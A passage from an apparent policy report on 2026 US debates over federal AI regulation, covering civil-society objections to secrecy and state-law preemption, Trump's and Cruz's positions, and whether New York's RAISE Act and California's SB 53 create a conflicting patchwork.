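Civil-society groups object most strongly to secrecy and the preemption of state laws. In September a coalition asked Trump to publish the review framework and develop it openly (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake", because states have acted on technology when Congress has not. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection in return for the power it took from the states.

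Opponents of new duties worry about China, the cost to smaller companies and having to obey many different state laws. Trump thinks AI companies should police themselves, and the accord largely allows this. Cruz is more open to oversight and wants a role for "independent judges" of AI safety, but he also wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls a "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger for AI rules in general than for the duties on frontier developers. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53, and a developer can meet both laws' incident-reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. The patchwork would be a bigger problem if one state required a licence or a test that another state's law made impossible, but neither California nor New York has done that.
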